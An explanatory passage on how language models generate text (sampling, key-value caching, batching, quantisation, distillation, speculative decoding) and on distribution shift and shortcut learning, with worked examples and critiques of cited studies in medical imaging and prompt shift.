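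A separate setting stops the program from storing the values a backward pass would need. This saves memory but does not turn off dropout, so it does not replace evaluation mode. Many large language models have no dropout and normalise across the units for a single token, which works the same way in both modes.

### One message through a language model

A program called a tokeniser first splits the user's message into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In Vulkan's example, "unhappiness" might become "un" and "happiness". In a chat service, the software also adds the earlier conversation and markers that show who wrote what. The network then looks up a learned list of numbers for each token, and these lists are the input to its first layer.

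The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, which engineers call prefill. All the tokens go through each layer side by side, and attention lets each one use information from the tokens before it. At the last position, the output layer gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get scores for the next. This phase, called decoding, continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer or reaches a length limit. Because each pass produces only one token, a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 passes, one after another.

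The program usually picks each token at random according to its probability. Temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours the highest scores. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Suppose the text so far is "The meeting has moved to" and only four tokens are possible:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 4 | 0.867 | 0.657 | 0.474 |
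| Friday | 3 | 0.117 | 0.242 | 0.287 |
| Monday | 2 | 0.016 | 0.089 | 0.174 |
| lunch | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.064 |

By convention, a temperature of zero means always taking the token with the highest score.

Real vocabularies often contain more than 100,000 tokens, and the very unlikely ones can have a significant combined probability. If that probability is 1% at each step, a 500-token answer has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them. Top-p sampling removes these unlikely tokens by keeping only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, then scaling their probabilities up to add to 1. With T = 1 and p = 0.8, it keeps Thursday and Friday, whose total is 0.899, and gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

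Because of this randomness, the same weights can give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A language model's test score therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the weights.

### The key-value cache

Each token has a value, a third list of numbers alongside the query and key that attention compares. The comparison scores determine how much of each token's value the model mixes in. A token never draws on later tokens, so its key and value stay the same as the text grows. The server can store them in a key-value cache and compute only the new token's entries at each step.

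Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, it would process 1,000 + 1,001 + … + 1,999 tokens, or about 1.5 million, instead of the 1,999 it processes with the cache.

The cost is memory. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. It stores both a key and a value, so each token needs

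2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

or 128 KiB. A conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 1 GiB, and one of 65,536 tokens needs 8 GiB. Meta's Llama 3 8B has these dimensions. Its 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes (GB) at 2 bytes each, so sixteen conversations of 8,192 tokens need slightly more memory than the model itself. The cache would be four times larger if the designers had not made groups of four query heads share one key-value head.

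A server can also keep the cache for text that many requests share, such as a company's standing instructions. This saves computation, which is reflected in lower prices. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra but discounts tokens read from a cache by 90%.

### Why servers batch requests

During decoding, the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. Each second, an Nvidia H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes from its memory and perform nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations. For Llama 3 8B, reading the weights for one token takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic could take as little as 0.016 milliseconds.

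A server therefore processes many users' requests together and reads the weights once for all of them, but each request still needs its own key-value cache. With one conversation of 8,192 tokens, the H100 reads 17.1 GB per step, which limits it to about 196 tokens per second. With 32 such conversations, it reads 50.4 GB per step, each step takes 15 milliseconds, and the limit is about 2,100 tokens per second in total. Total throughput is eleven times as high, but each user gets only 66 tokens per second.

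Answers vary in length, so servers usually let requests join and leave the batch after any token. A classifier has the same trade-off between speed for one user and total output. A phone app that labels one photograph has nothing to batch, but a hospital that reanalyses its archive overnight can use batches as large as memory allows.

### What an answer costs

For a model with N weights, the forward pass accounts for about 2N of the 6N operations that training needs per token. Inference costs the same 2N for every token of the prompt and the answer, so serving M tokens uses as much computing as training on D tokens did when

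2NM = 6ND, or M = 3D.

The number of weights cancels out, so a model of any size trained on 2 trillion tokens reaches this point after serving 6 trillion. At 2,000 tokens per request, that would take more than eight years with a million requests a day, or a month with 100 million.

Counting operations underestimates the cost of generated tokens because decoding leaves much of the processor idle. GPT-6 Astra's output tokens cost $50 per million, five times the price of its input tokens. For a popular model, spending on inference could therefore exceed spending on training well before M reaches 3D.

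### Longer reasoning

One pass through the network does a limited amount of computation, and some problems need more. If the model writes out intermediate steps, each result goes into the context and later passes can build on it. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train many recent models to reason this way before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning the model does.

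ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a measurement from September 2026. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and the score depends on whether a model succeeds and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize used two programs, called harnesses, to connect the model to the games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

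| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Total cost, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the score more than tripled from low to maximum reasoning effort, with smaller gains at the higher levels. However, the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort. The total cost was lowest at maximum effort, possibly because better plans reduced the number of turns. With the Provider Adapter, effort made little difference because every score was already near the maximum. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a newer model, GPT-6.2, at 100%.

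Running a model at a higher effort setting usually costs more. On the tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort. At maximum effort, it produced 27,000 output tokens per task.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the number of reasoning tokens directly by cutting a 32-billion-weight model off at a set limit and adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have finished early. On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 46.5% with 4,000 and 55.8% with 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% with 16,000. They interpret the decline as overthinking, in which further reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct answer. This evidence is weak, because 0.9 points is only about half a problem. The figures are also inconsistent. With one fixed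 answer per problem, each accuracy should be a whole number of sixtieths, and these are not. Beyond 12,000 tokens, the paper reports 55 more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but the model had only about 33 correct answers at that point.

The early rise and later flattening are more credible because other work found the same pattern. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy levelled off at a moderate amount of computing on easy mathematics, and at a much higher amount on AIME and graduate-level science questions.

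On some tasks, extra effort brings little or no improvement. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether models can organise scattered information. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens and its score changed by −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7. Combining three runs by majority vote tripled the number of tokens and added 0.5 points. Using the reference answer to pick the best of the three would have added 4.5 points, so some runs were better than others, but voting did not reliably select them.

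### Quantisation

Developers also make inference cheaper by approximating the trained network. Quantisation stores the weights, and sometimes the layers' outputs and the key-value cache, as small whole numbers. For a weight w and a scale s,

q = round(w/s) and ŵ = s × q

where q is the stored number and ŵ the value that the network uses. With 4 bits, q can run from −8 to 7. Suppose a group of weights is 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04. Setting s to 0.1 makes the largest weight fit, and the stored numbers are 7, −3, 1 and 0. The network then uses 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. Rounding moves a weight by at most half of s, unless the weight lies outside the range.

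One unusually large weight can make the rounding much less accurate. If the 0.70 were 7.0, s would have to be 1, and the other three weights would all become zero. To limit this error, programs give each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale. More complex methods reduce the error further. As GPTQ rounds the weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far, and AWQ protects the weights that multiply the largest inputs.

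Storing the weights of Llama 3 8B in 4 bits each shrinks the model from 16 GB to a little over 4 GB. Average test scores often hardly change, but scores on hard tasks can still drop. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested a 32-billion-weight model with its weights, layer outputs and cache all reduced to 4 bits. The model lost nothing on primary-school arithmetic, 1.40 points on mixed mathematics problems and 4.17 points on competition problems.

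Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found a larger gap with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model:

| Version | General tasks, average | Reasoning tasks, average | AIME 2025 | Short programs (MBPP) | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 63.7 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 92 | – |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 65.3 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 65 | +42.5% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 60.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 90 | +12.0% |
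| 4-bit, AWQ | 63.3 | 73.2 | 80.0 | 94 | +8.2% |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 60.3 | 45.7 | 20.0 | 41 | +276.1% |

Plain rounding cut the number of correct answers on AIME from 23 to 15 out of 30. That is a small sample, but the score also fell by 27 points on 100 programming problems. A developer who checked only the general tasks would miss these losses and conclude that rounding had improved the model. AWQ kept the scores at 4 bits but lost most of the AIME score at 3 bits.

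Measuring only accuracy can also miss a loss of speed. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, kept its reasoning average under plain 4-bit rounding (75.6 compared with 74.8), but its reasoning was 43% longer. For Qwen3-4B, the 4-bit format raised tokens per second by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, yet one set of reasoning problems took 292 seconds, compared with 285 at 16 bits. Lian and colleagues ran everything at temperature zero, which Qwen's developers advise against for reasoning because it can cause endless repetition. The increases in length might therefore be smaller at the recommended settings.

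*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) also found that quantisation lowers accuracy and lengthens reasoning together. With 3-bit AWQ, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0% while its average reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Larger models lost less accuracy, and a 14-billion-weight model lost only 4.0 points on average. Developers should therefore test the quantised version itself on the hardest tasks they expect it to do, and count its tokens. Lian and colleagues found that simulating the rounding during further training was a more promising remedy than asking the model to be brief.

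### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. For a classifier, the student's loss on one example can be

L = −Σ_i t_i ln p_i

where t_i is the teacher's probability for category i and p_i the student's. An ordinary label only says that a photograph shows a cat. A teacher that gives 0.70 to cat, 0.25 to lynx and 0.05 to dog also shows the student which categories look alike, so each example carries more information.

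With language models, developers often fine-tune the student on answers generated by the teacher. DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token. One of the students has 7 billion, so it needs about a fifth of the computing per token. Distillation produces a different network, whereas quantisation approximates each weight of the existing one, so the student can make its own errors as well as reproduce the teacher's. The teacher's test scores therefore don't carry over, and the student needs a full set of tests.

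### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation and can do so without changing the model's output distribution. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model then scores them all in a single pass, as it does with a prompt. Since decoding leaves the processor mostly idle, checking five tokens takes little longer than generating one.

If the draft model assigns probability q to a proposed token and the target model assigns it p, the program accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, p − q). *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that this gives each token exactly the probability p. A token is output as an accepted proposal with probability q × min(1, p/q) = min(p, q) and as a replacement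 with probability p − min(p, q), for a total of p.

| Token | Draft, q | Target, p | Accepted | From replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

*A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof from single tokens to whole texts. A bad draft model makes generation slower but no less accurate. The guarantee is relative to the target model, so if the target is a quantised network, the output has that network's errors.

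The gain depends on how often the target model accepts the proposed tokens. If it accepts each with probability 0.8, four proposals yield 3.4 tokens per pass on average, and eight yield only 4.3. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) found that acceptance falls the further a token is into the draft, so long drafts do worse than this calculation suggests. The gain also shrinks on a busy server, where large batches already use the spare arithmetic capacity.

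Some implementations are inexact. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a simpler variant, also in wide use, draws the replacement from p itself, which avoids storing the draft model's probabilities. In the example above, this variant would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16, so C would appear about half as often as it would when sampling directly from the target model.

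## Why does accuracy fall when the inputs differ from the training data?

Distribution shift is a difference between P_train(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y in training, and P_use(x, y), their joint distribution in use. The training and test examples both come from P_train, and the cases that arrive after release come from P_use.

### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

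P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of each label for a given input, and P(x | y) is the probability of each input among cases with a given label. The kinds of shift are usually named according to which factor changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y \| x) | Snow covers road signs that a network learned from summer photographs |
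| Label shift | P(y), how common each label is | P(x \| y) | An epidemic makes flu more common, but its symptoms are the same |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x), the relation between input and label | Often P(x) | A new guideline changes which patients count as ill |

Concept shift does the most direct damage, because the right answer to the same input is now different. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. A patient with a reading of 135/85 was below the threshold one day and above it the next. A network trained on older records would keep giving the old label, and more old records would not help. The developer needs new labels. (The relation can also break because the network relied on a feature, such as a hospital's stamp on a scan, that predicts the label only in the training data.)

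Real cases often combine several kinds of shift. If a tumour classifier moves from a cancer hospital to a screening programme, tumours become rarer and tend to be smaller, so both P(y) and P(x | y) change.

### Why unfamiliar inputs cause errors

Under pure covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Accuracy can still fall because the new mix may contain more inputs that are hard for anyone, such as blurred photographs, or inputs for which the training examples did little to determine the network's output.

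Fitting a straight line illustrates the second effect. Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line with the smallest average squared error is y = x − 1/6, which is never wrong by more than 1/6 in that range. At x = 3 it gives 2.83, but the right answer is 9. A neural network can fit much more complex curves than a line can, but the loss only penalises errors on the training examples, so a low loss is little evidence that the network will be accurate far away from them.

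How much damage a change does also depends on the network. Suppose one network computes the score 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another computes 0.1x₁ + 3x₂. If an ageing sensor raises x₂ by 1, the first score changes by 0.1 and the second by 3. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, turns this idea into a bound for a network with fixed weights:

Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(X_t) Ẋ_t‖² dt

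where r is the expected loss at a random moment in a deployment of length T, J(X_t) is the list of slopes of the network's score at the current input, Ẋ_t is the speed and direction in which the inputs are moving, and β limits how strongly the loss responds to the score. The bound is small if the inputs hardly move or if the network is flat in the direction of movement.

This suggests training a network to be less sensitive along the directions in which its inputs are likely to drift. Landers tested the idea on ten successive batches of readings from a gas-sensor array, with 128 numbers per reading. Reducing sensitivity along four drift directions estimated before deployment worked better than reducing it along any of ten random sets of four. Adding a weaker penalty on sensitivity in all other directions lowered the deployment loss further in all ten paired runs, which suggests that the estimated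 directions had missed some of the drift. The bound covers only how much the loss varies over time, so a network whose loss is constantly high also satisfies it. It also assumes that the relation between inputs and labels does not change.

### Importance weighting

If only the mix of inputs has changed, developers can correct for it by giving each training example the weight

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

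An input that is three times as common in use as in training counts three times. The weighted average loss on the old data then equals the average loss in use, because P_train(x) cancels:

Σ P_train(x) w(x) P(y | x) ℓ(x, y) = Σ P_use(x) P(y | x) ℓ(x, y)

Suppose 80% of a hospital's test scans come from an old scanner and 20% from a new one, with error rates of 4% and 15%. The test error is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 15% = 6.2%. The hospital then moves most of its work to the new scanner, and the shares become 30% and 70%. Each scanner's weight is its new share divided by its old share, which gives 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Without labelling any new scans, the hospital can use these weights to estimate the new error as 0.8 × 0.375 × 4% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 15% = 11.7%.

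Nobody can write down P_train(x) or P_use(x) for photographs, but the weight requires only an estimate of the ratio P_use(x)/P_train(x). A developer can get this estimate by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input probability d of being new, the input's weight is d/(1 − d).

Reweighting fails when the training data contain no examples of some inputs that occur in use. No weight can turn summer photographs into snowy ones. It becomes unreliable when such examples exist but are rare. A set of n weighted examples is worth roughly

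n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

unweighted ones. In the scanner example, 1,000 test scans are worth about 390. If only 1% of them had come from the new scanner, its weight would be 70 and the 1,000 scans would be worth about 20, since the estimate would depend almost entirely on ten scans. Reweighting also gives the wrong answer if P(y | x) has changed, because the old labels are then wrong for the new conditions.

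Importance weights often have less effect on a large network than on a straight line fitted to the same data. The line cannot fit every point, so the weights determine which ones it fits best. A large network can often fit them all, which leaves losses close to zero, and multiplying such a loss by 3.5 changes little. Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that the effect of importance weights on deep networks faded as training went on, although measures against overfitting, such as early stopping, preserved some of it. Weighting is therefore more reliable for estimating a network's accuracy in use than for retraining the network.

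### When a condition becomes rare

Label shift can make a classifier much less useful without changing its accuracy. For example, a test might detect 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clear 90% of those who do not (its specificity). The developers try it on 1,000 people, half of whom are ill, and a clinic then uses it on 1,000 people, 2% of whom are ill.

| | 500 of 1,000 ill | 20 of 1,000 ill |
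|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Healthy and flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Ill and missed | 50 | 2 |
| Healthy and cleared | 450 | 882 |
| Precision | 90% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

In the clinic, only 18 of the 116 alarms are right. With sensitivity s, specificity c and a share π of people who are ill, the general formula is

precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

When π is small, there are so many healthy people that even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true cases. Accuracy stays at 90% here because the test is right equally often about ill and healthy people. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 80.3%.

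Under pure label shift, the network's probabilities can be corrected by multiplying the odds of illness by the odds in the new population and dividing by the odds in the training data. If a network trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people gives a probability of 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. In the clinic, the population odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 49, a probability of about 0.16. This assumes that ill people look the same in the clinic as in the training data. If the clinic sees earlier and milder cases, the sensitivity will probably also be below 90%, and measuring the drop requires labelled cases from the clinic.

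### Rebuilt and shifted test sets

Accuracy can drop even when researchers try to avoid any shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, taking new photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the original instructions. The new images were still slightly harder, and the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

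Chance could account for only about one percentage point of this, since the new set had 10,000 images. Across all the models, the scores lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues doubted that tuning to the old test images had caused the drop, mainly because the slope was above 1. They could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidate images for the new set.

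In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the drop to the way the ImageNetV2 team selected images. The team had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who accepted each image as an example of its category. With only a few workers per image, some poor images got high shares by luck, which made the new set harder than intended. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points in their comparison remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 remains a common test of robustness, but its drop in accuracy is now better evidence of how much scores depend on the choice of images than of a general failure to recognise new photographs.

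Larger shifts are the subject of Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. Tumour slides come from a hospital that contributed nothing to training, wildlife photographs from new cameras, and product reviews from new users. The benchmark treats the data as a mixture

P(x, y) = Σ q_d P_d(x, y)

where each domain d, such as a hospital or a region, has its own distribution P_d and a share q_d of the total. Some of the datasets test domains that had a share of zero in training. Others test domains that were present but perhaps rare, and often score the network on the domain where it does worst. A network that identified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa. A smaller share of African training images may explain part of that gap, but the African images could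 also be harder to classify.

Models trained in the ordinary way were less accurate under shift on all ten datasets, and existing methods for handling shifts did not close the gap. Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which performance dropped, so the results do not show how common harmful shifts are. They left out several realistic shifts that had no appreciable effect, including driving scenes from different locations and restaurant reviews from different users and years. An extension in 2021 added unlabelled examples from the new domains, but methods that used them also had limited success.

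Accuracy before a shift is still a useful guide to which model will do best after it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found strong correlations between accuracy on the old and new distributions for satellite images, wildlife photographs, and variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The pattern held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training, but was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for the WILDS tumour slides. A strong correlation also doesn't indicate how far accuracy will drop. On ImageNetV2, all the models lost accuracy even though their ranking hardly changed.

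*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation. To fit a wrong label, a network may have to use details that have nothing to do with the category. These details may have little effect on test images from the same source but change many predictions on images where they vary more. A network that fits its training data more closely can then score higher on the old distribution and lower on the new one. The paper proves a lower bound on the error under shift only for linear classifiers, so it explains how a reversal can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

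Biologists have the same problem with software that identifies animals. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) cite a network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap photographs from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on photographs from its training domain and as little as 36% accurate on other datasets. They argue that there are too many combinations of distance, angle, background and species for any test set to cover, and that most measures of how well a model transfers are severely misleading outside tightly controlled uses.

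Their article in *PLOS Biology* is a Perspective, which presents an argument and no new experiments. The 36% figure is the worst result among the datasets in that comparison, and the claim about most measures goes further than the evidence, given how often rankings carry over. But their practical advice is sound. They want authors to publish their test images, state the conditions under which a score should hold, and link to tools that let users try a model on their own labelled data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. A crash rate measured on one set of roads and in one set of weather conditions can't support a claim about other conditions without further evidence.

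### Medical screening in use

Covariate shift affected Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand. Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 on its use in 11 clinics, where nurses photographed patients' eyes, sometimes in rooms that were not dark enough. The software had performed as well as specialists in earlier tests, but it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Nurses then had to retake the photographs or refer patients to a specialist, sometimes even when they saw no sign of disease.

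In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a later prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images. These results are consistent with the earlier study, because software can be accurate on the photographs it accepts and still be of little use to patients whose photographs it rejects. A clinic therefore has to measure both the software's accuracy and how many photographs it rejects. In 2024, Google announced that it was licensing the software to partners in Thailand and India.

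In a more recent case, from breast screening in Britain, the network stayed accurate but its threshold did not suit the new data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google system, tested on 115,973 women's mammograms from 2015 and 2016, found more cancers than the first human reader and recommended recalling 6.5% of the women for further examination. The researchers then ran the system at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care, using a threshold based on data from 2016. In about the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

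The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random woman with cancer gets a higher score than a random woman without it, was 0.98 both before and after the shift. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while the system flags more women. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 6.5% of these women. If every woman's score rises by a third of a standard deviation, the order stays the same, but the threshold now flags about 12% of the healthy women. Newer equipment may have contributed to the shift. In the older data, the system flagged 10.9% of women photographed with a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those photographed with an older one. The estimate of 0.98 for 2023 is based on only 73 cancers, so a modest loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

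Results were better in Germany, where the software's thresholds carried over well to new examinations. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites with machines from five manufacturers. The software labels the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist clears one of the most suspicious examinations, the software shows an alert and marks the area to check. Its developers set both thresholds on separate records representative of German screening, aiming to label 60% of examinations as normal and mark 1.5% as highly suspicious. The actual shares were 56.7% and 1.5%.

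Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the software and 5.7 when they did not. The increase was 17.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 30.8%, and the share of women recalled did not rise. Alerts led radiologists to find 204 cancers they had first passed over, but radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had labelled as normal.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some preferred it for examinations already labelled as normal, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the examinations so that the two groups had a similar mix of readers and software labels. This correction matters a great deal, because the unweighted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only about 8%. Some of the researchers also work for the company that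 makes the software. Eisemann and colleagues cite a 20% increase in detection in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, which gives the result some support. PRAIM measured radiologists and software together, so it does not establish that the network alone was as accurate as in its tests. It does show that a medical network can be useful across many sites and machines when its thresholds suit the population and a person can overrule it.

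### Shifting prompts

A language model's inputs change whenever its users or their requests do. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They used the first prompt and answer from each of about 479,000 English conversations, and grouped them by date, place and type of user. They defined the user types by how early someone first appeared in the data and how many prompts that person sent per day.

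The researchers fine-tuned each of three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. In each of 192 settings, one of these models answered 100 prompts from a later period, another type of user or another place than its training data. A second copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on prompts that matched the new setting, answered the same 100 prompts. GPT-4o then judged which answer to each prompt was better.

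| Source of the new prompts | Settings | Similarity to training prompts | Lost to the matched model | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Another type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Another place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The similarity measure, MAUVE, approaches 1 when two distributions match and averaged 0.96 for random samples of the prompts. The percentages are averages over the three base models and do not quite add up to 100.

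The study's abstract reports large performance drops with a "73% average loss". This figure is the average share of comparisons that a model lost to its matched model, not a fall in accuracy, and a model could lose 73% of comparisons with answers that are only slightly worse. Even equally good models lose some comparisons to each other. With as many ties as in the first row, each would lose about 41%, so the 44% loss rate for later prompts points to a small disadvantage. In that comparison, both models trained on early prompts, and the matched model also trained on some from the period being tested.

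The results for users and places are far more lopsided, and the measured shift does not fully explain them. Prompts from another type of user were more similar to the training prompts than those from a later period were, yet the loss rate was twice as high. One possible reason is that heavy users often send the same template with small changes, so the matched model may have trained on prompts very similar to those in the evaluation. Some of the geographical effect may come from language, since one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French. The only judge was another language model, which may be biased. A win rate of 1% or 2% between two fine-tuned copies of one base model is surprising enough to need independent replication, ideally with human judges.

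### Has broader pretraining reduced the losses?

Seegmiller and Preum conclude that pretraining does not prevent the loss of performance when prompts shift. Their experiments cannot fully settle this, because both models in every comparison had the same pretraining. The results suggest that pretrained models still do better when fine-tuned on matching prompts, but they don't show how much worse the models would have done with narrower pretraining.

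In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. Its largest version and a ResNet trained only on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1% and the ResNet 64.3%. On sketches of the same categories, the scores were 60.2% and 25.2%. The broader training had therefore reduced the drop in accuracy on sketches from 51 points to 16. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested several possible explanations for this smaller drop and found that the main one was the diversity of CLIP's training images, not its use of captions.

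Robustness has improved similarly for text, but less completely. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2020 that pretrained transformers were more robust to shifts than earlier language networks. But Seegmiller and Preum cite later work in which language models still often did 20% worse on shifted versions of standard language tasks. They also cite a study in which reading comprehension fell by up to 70% as passages became less like the versions in the pretraining text.

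Broader pretraining probably helps partly because a web-scale collection already contains sketches, so a sketch is no longer an unfamiliar input. Udandarao and colleagues found in 2024 that image models like CLIP did better on concepts that appeared more often in their pretraining data, and that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by roughly the same factor. This suggests that broader pretraining helps least with rare inputs, such as an uncommon disease or a rarely photographed species.

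## What if the network learned a different rule from the one intended?

Labelled examples rule out many rules, but more than one will still fit unless the examples cover every possible input. The symmetry task that Rumelhart and colleagues used had 64 possible inputs. If they had kept four of them out of training, the other 60 labels would have fitted 2⁴ = 16 different rules, one for each way of labelling the missing four. There are vastly more possible photographs than examples in any dataset, so an enormous number of rules fit. Which one a network learns depends on its design, its starting weights and gradient descent, as well as on the data.

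Some of these rules rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions that matter when the model is deployed. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of relying on shortcuts. The network learns a shortcut during training, and a distribution shift later exposes it.

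### A background that agrees with 95% of the labels

Suppose a developer has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. In 950 of them, the cow is on grass or the camel is on sand. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped. The test set has the same mix, so a rule based only on the background would be right 95% of the time. A rule based only on the animal's shape is right 93% of the time, whatever the background.

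| Photographs | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 100% | 93% |
| Unusual background | 0% | 93% |
| Whole test set (95% usual) | 95% | 93% |
| In use, if background and animal are unrelated | 50% | 93% |

A developer who chose by test score would pick the background rule, and combining the two features wouldn't help. If their errors are independent, the background adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the log-odds of the animal it indicates, and the shape adds ln(0.93/0.07) = 2.59. When they disagree, the background is right with a probability of 0.59 in the training distribution, so even a perfectly trained network would follow it and learn the wrong rule.

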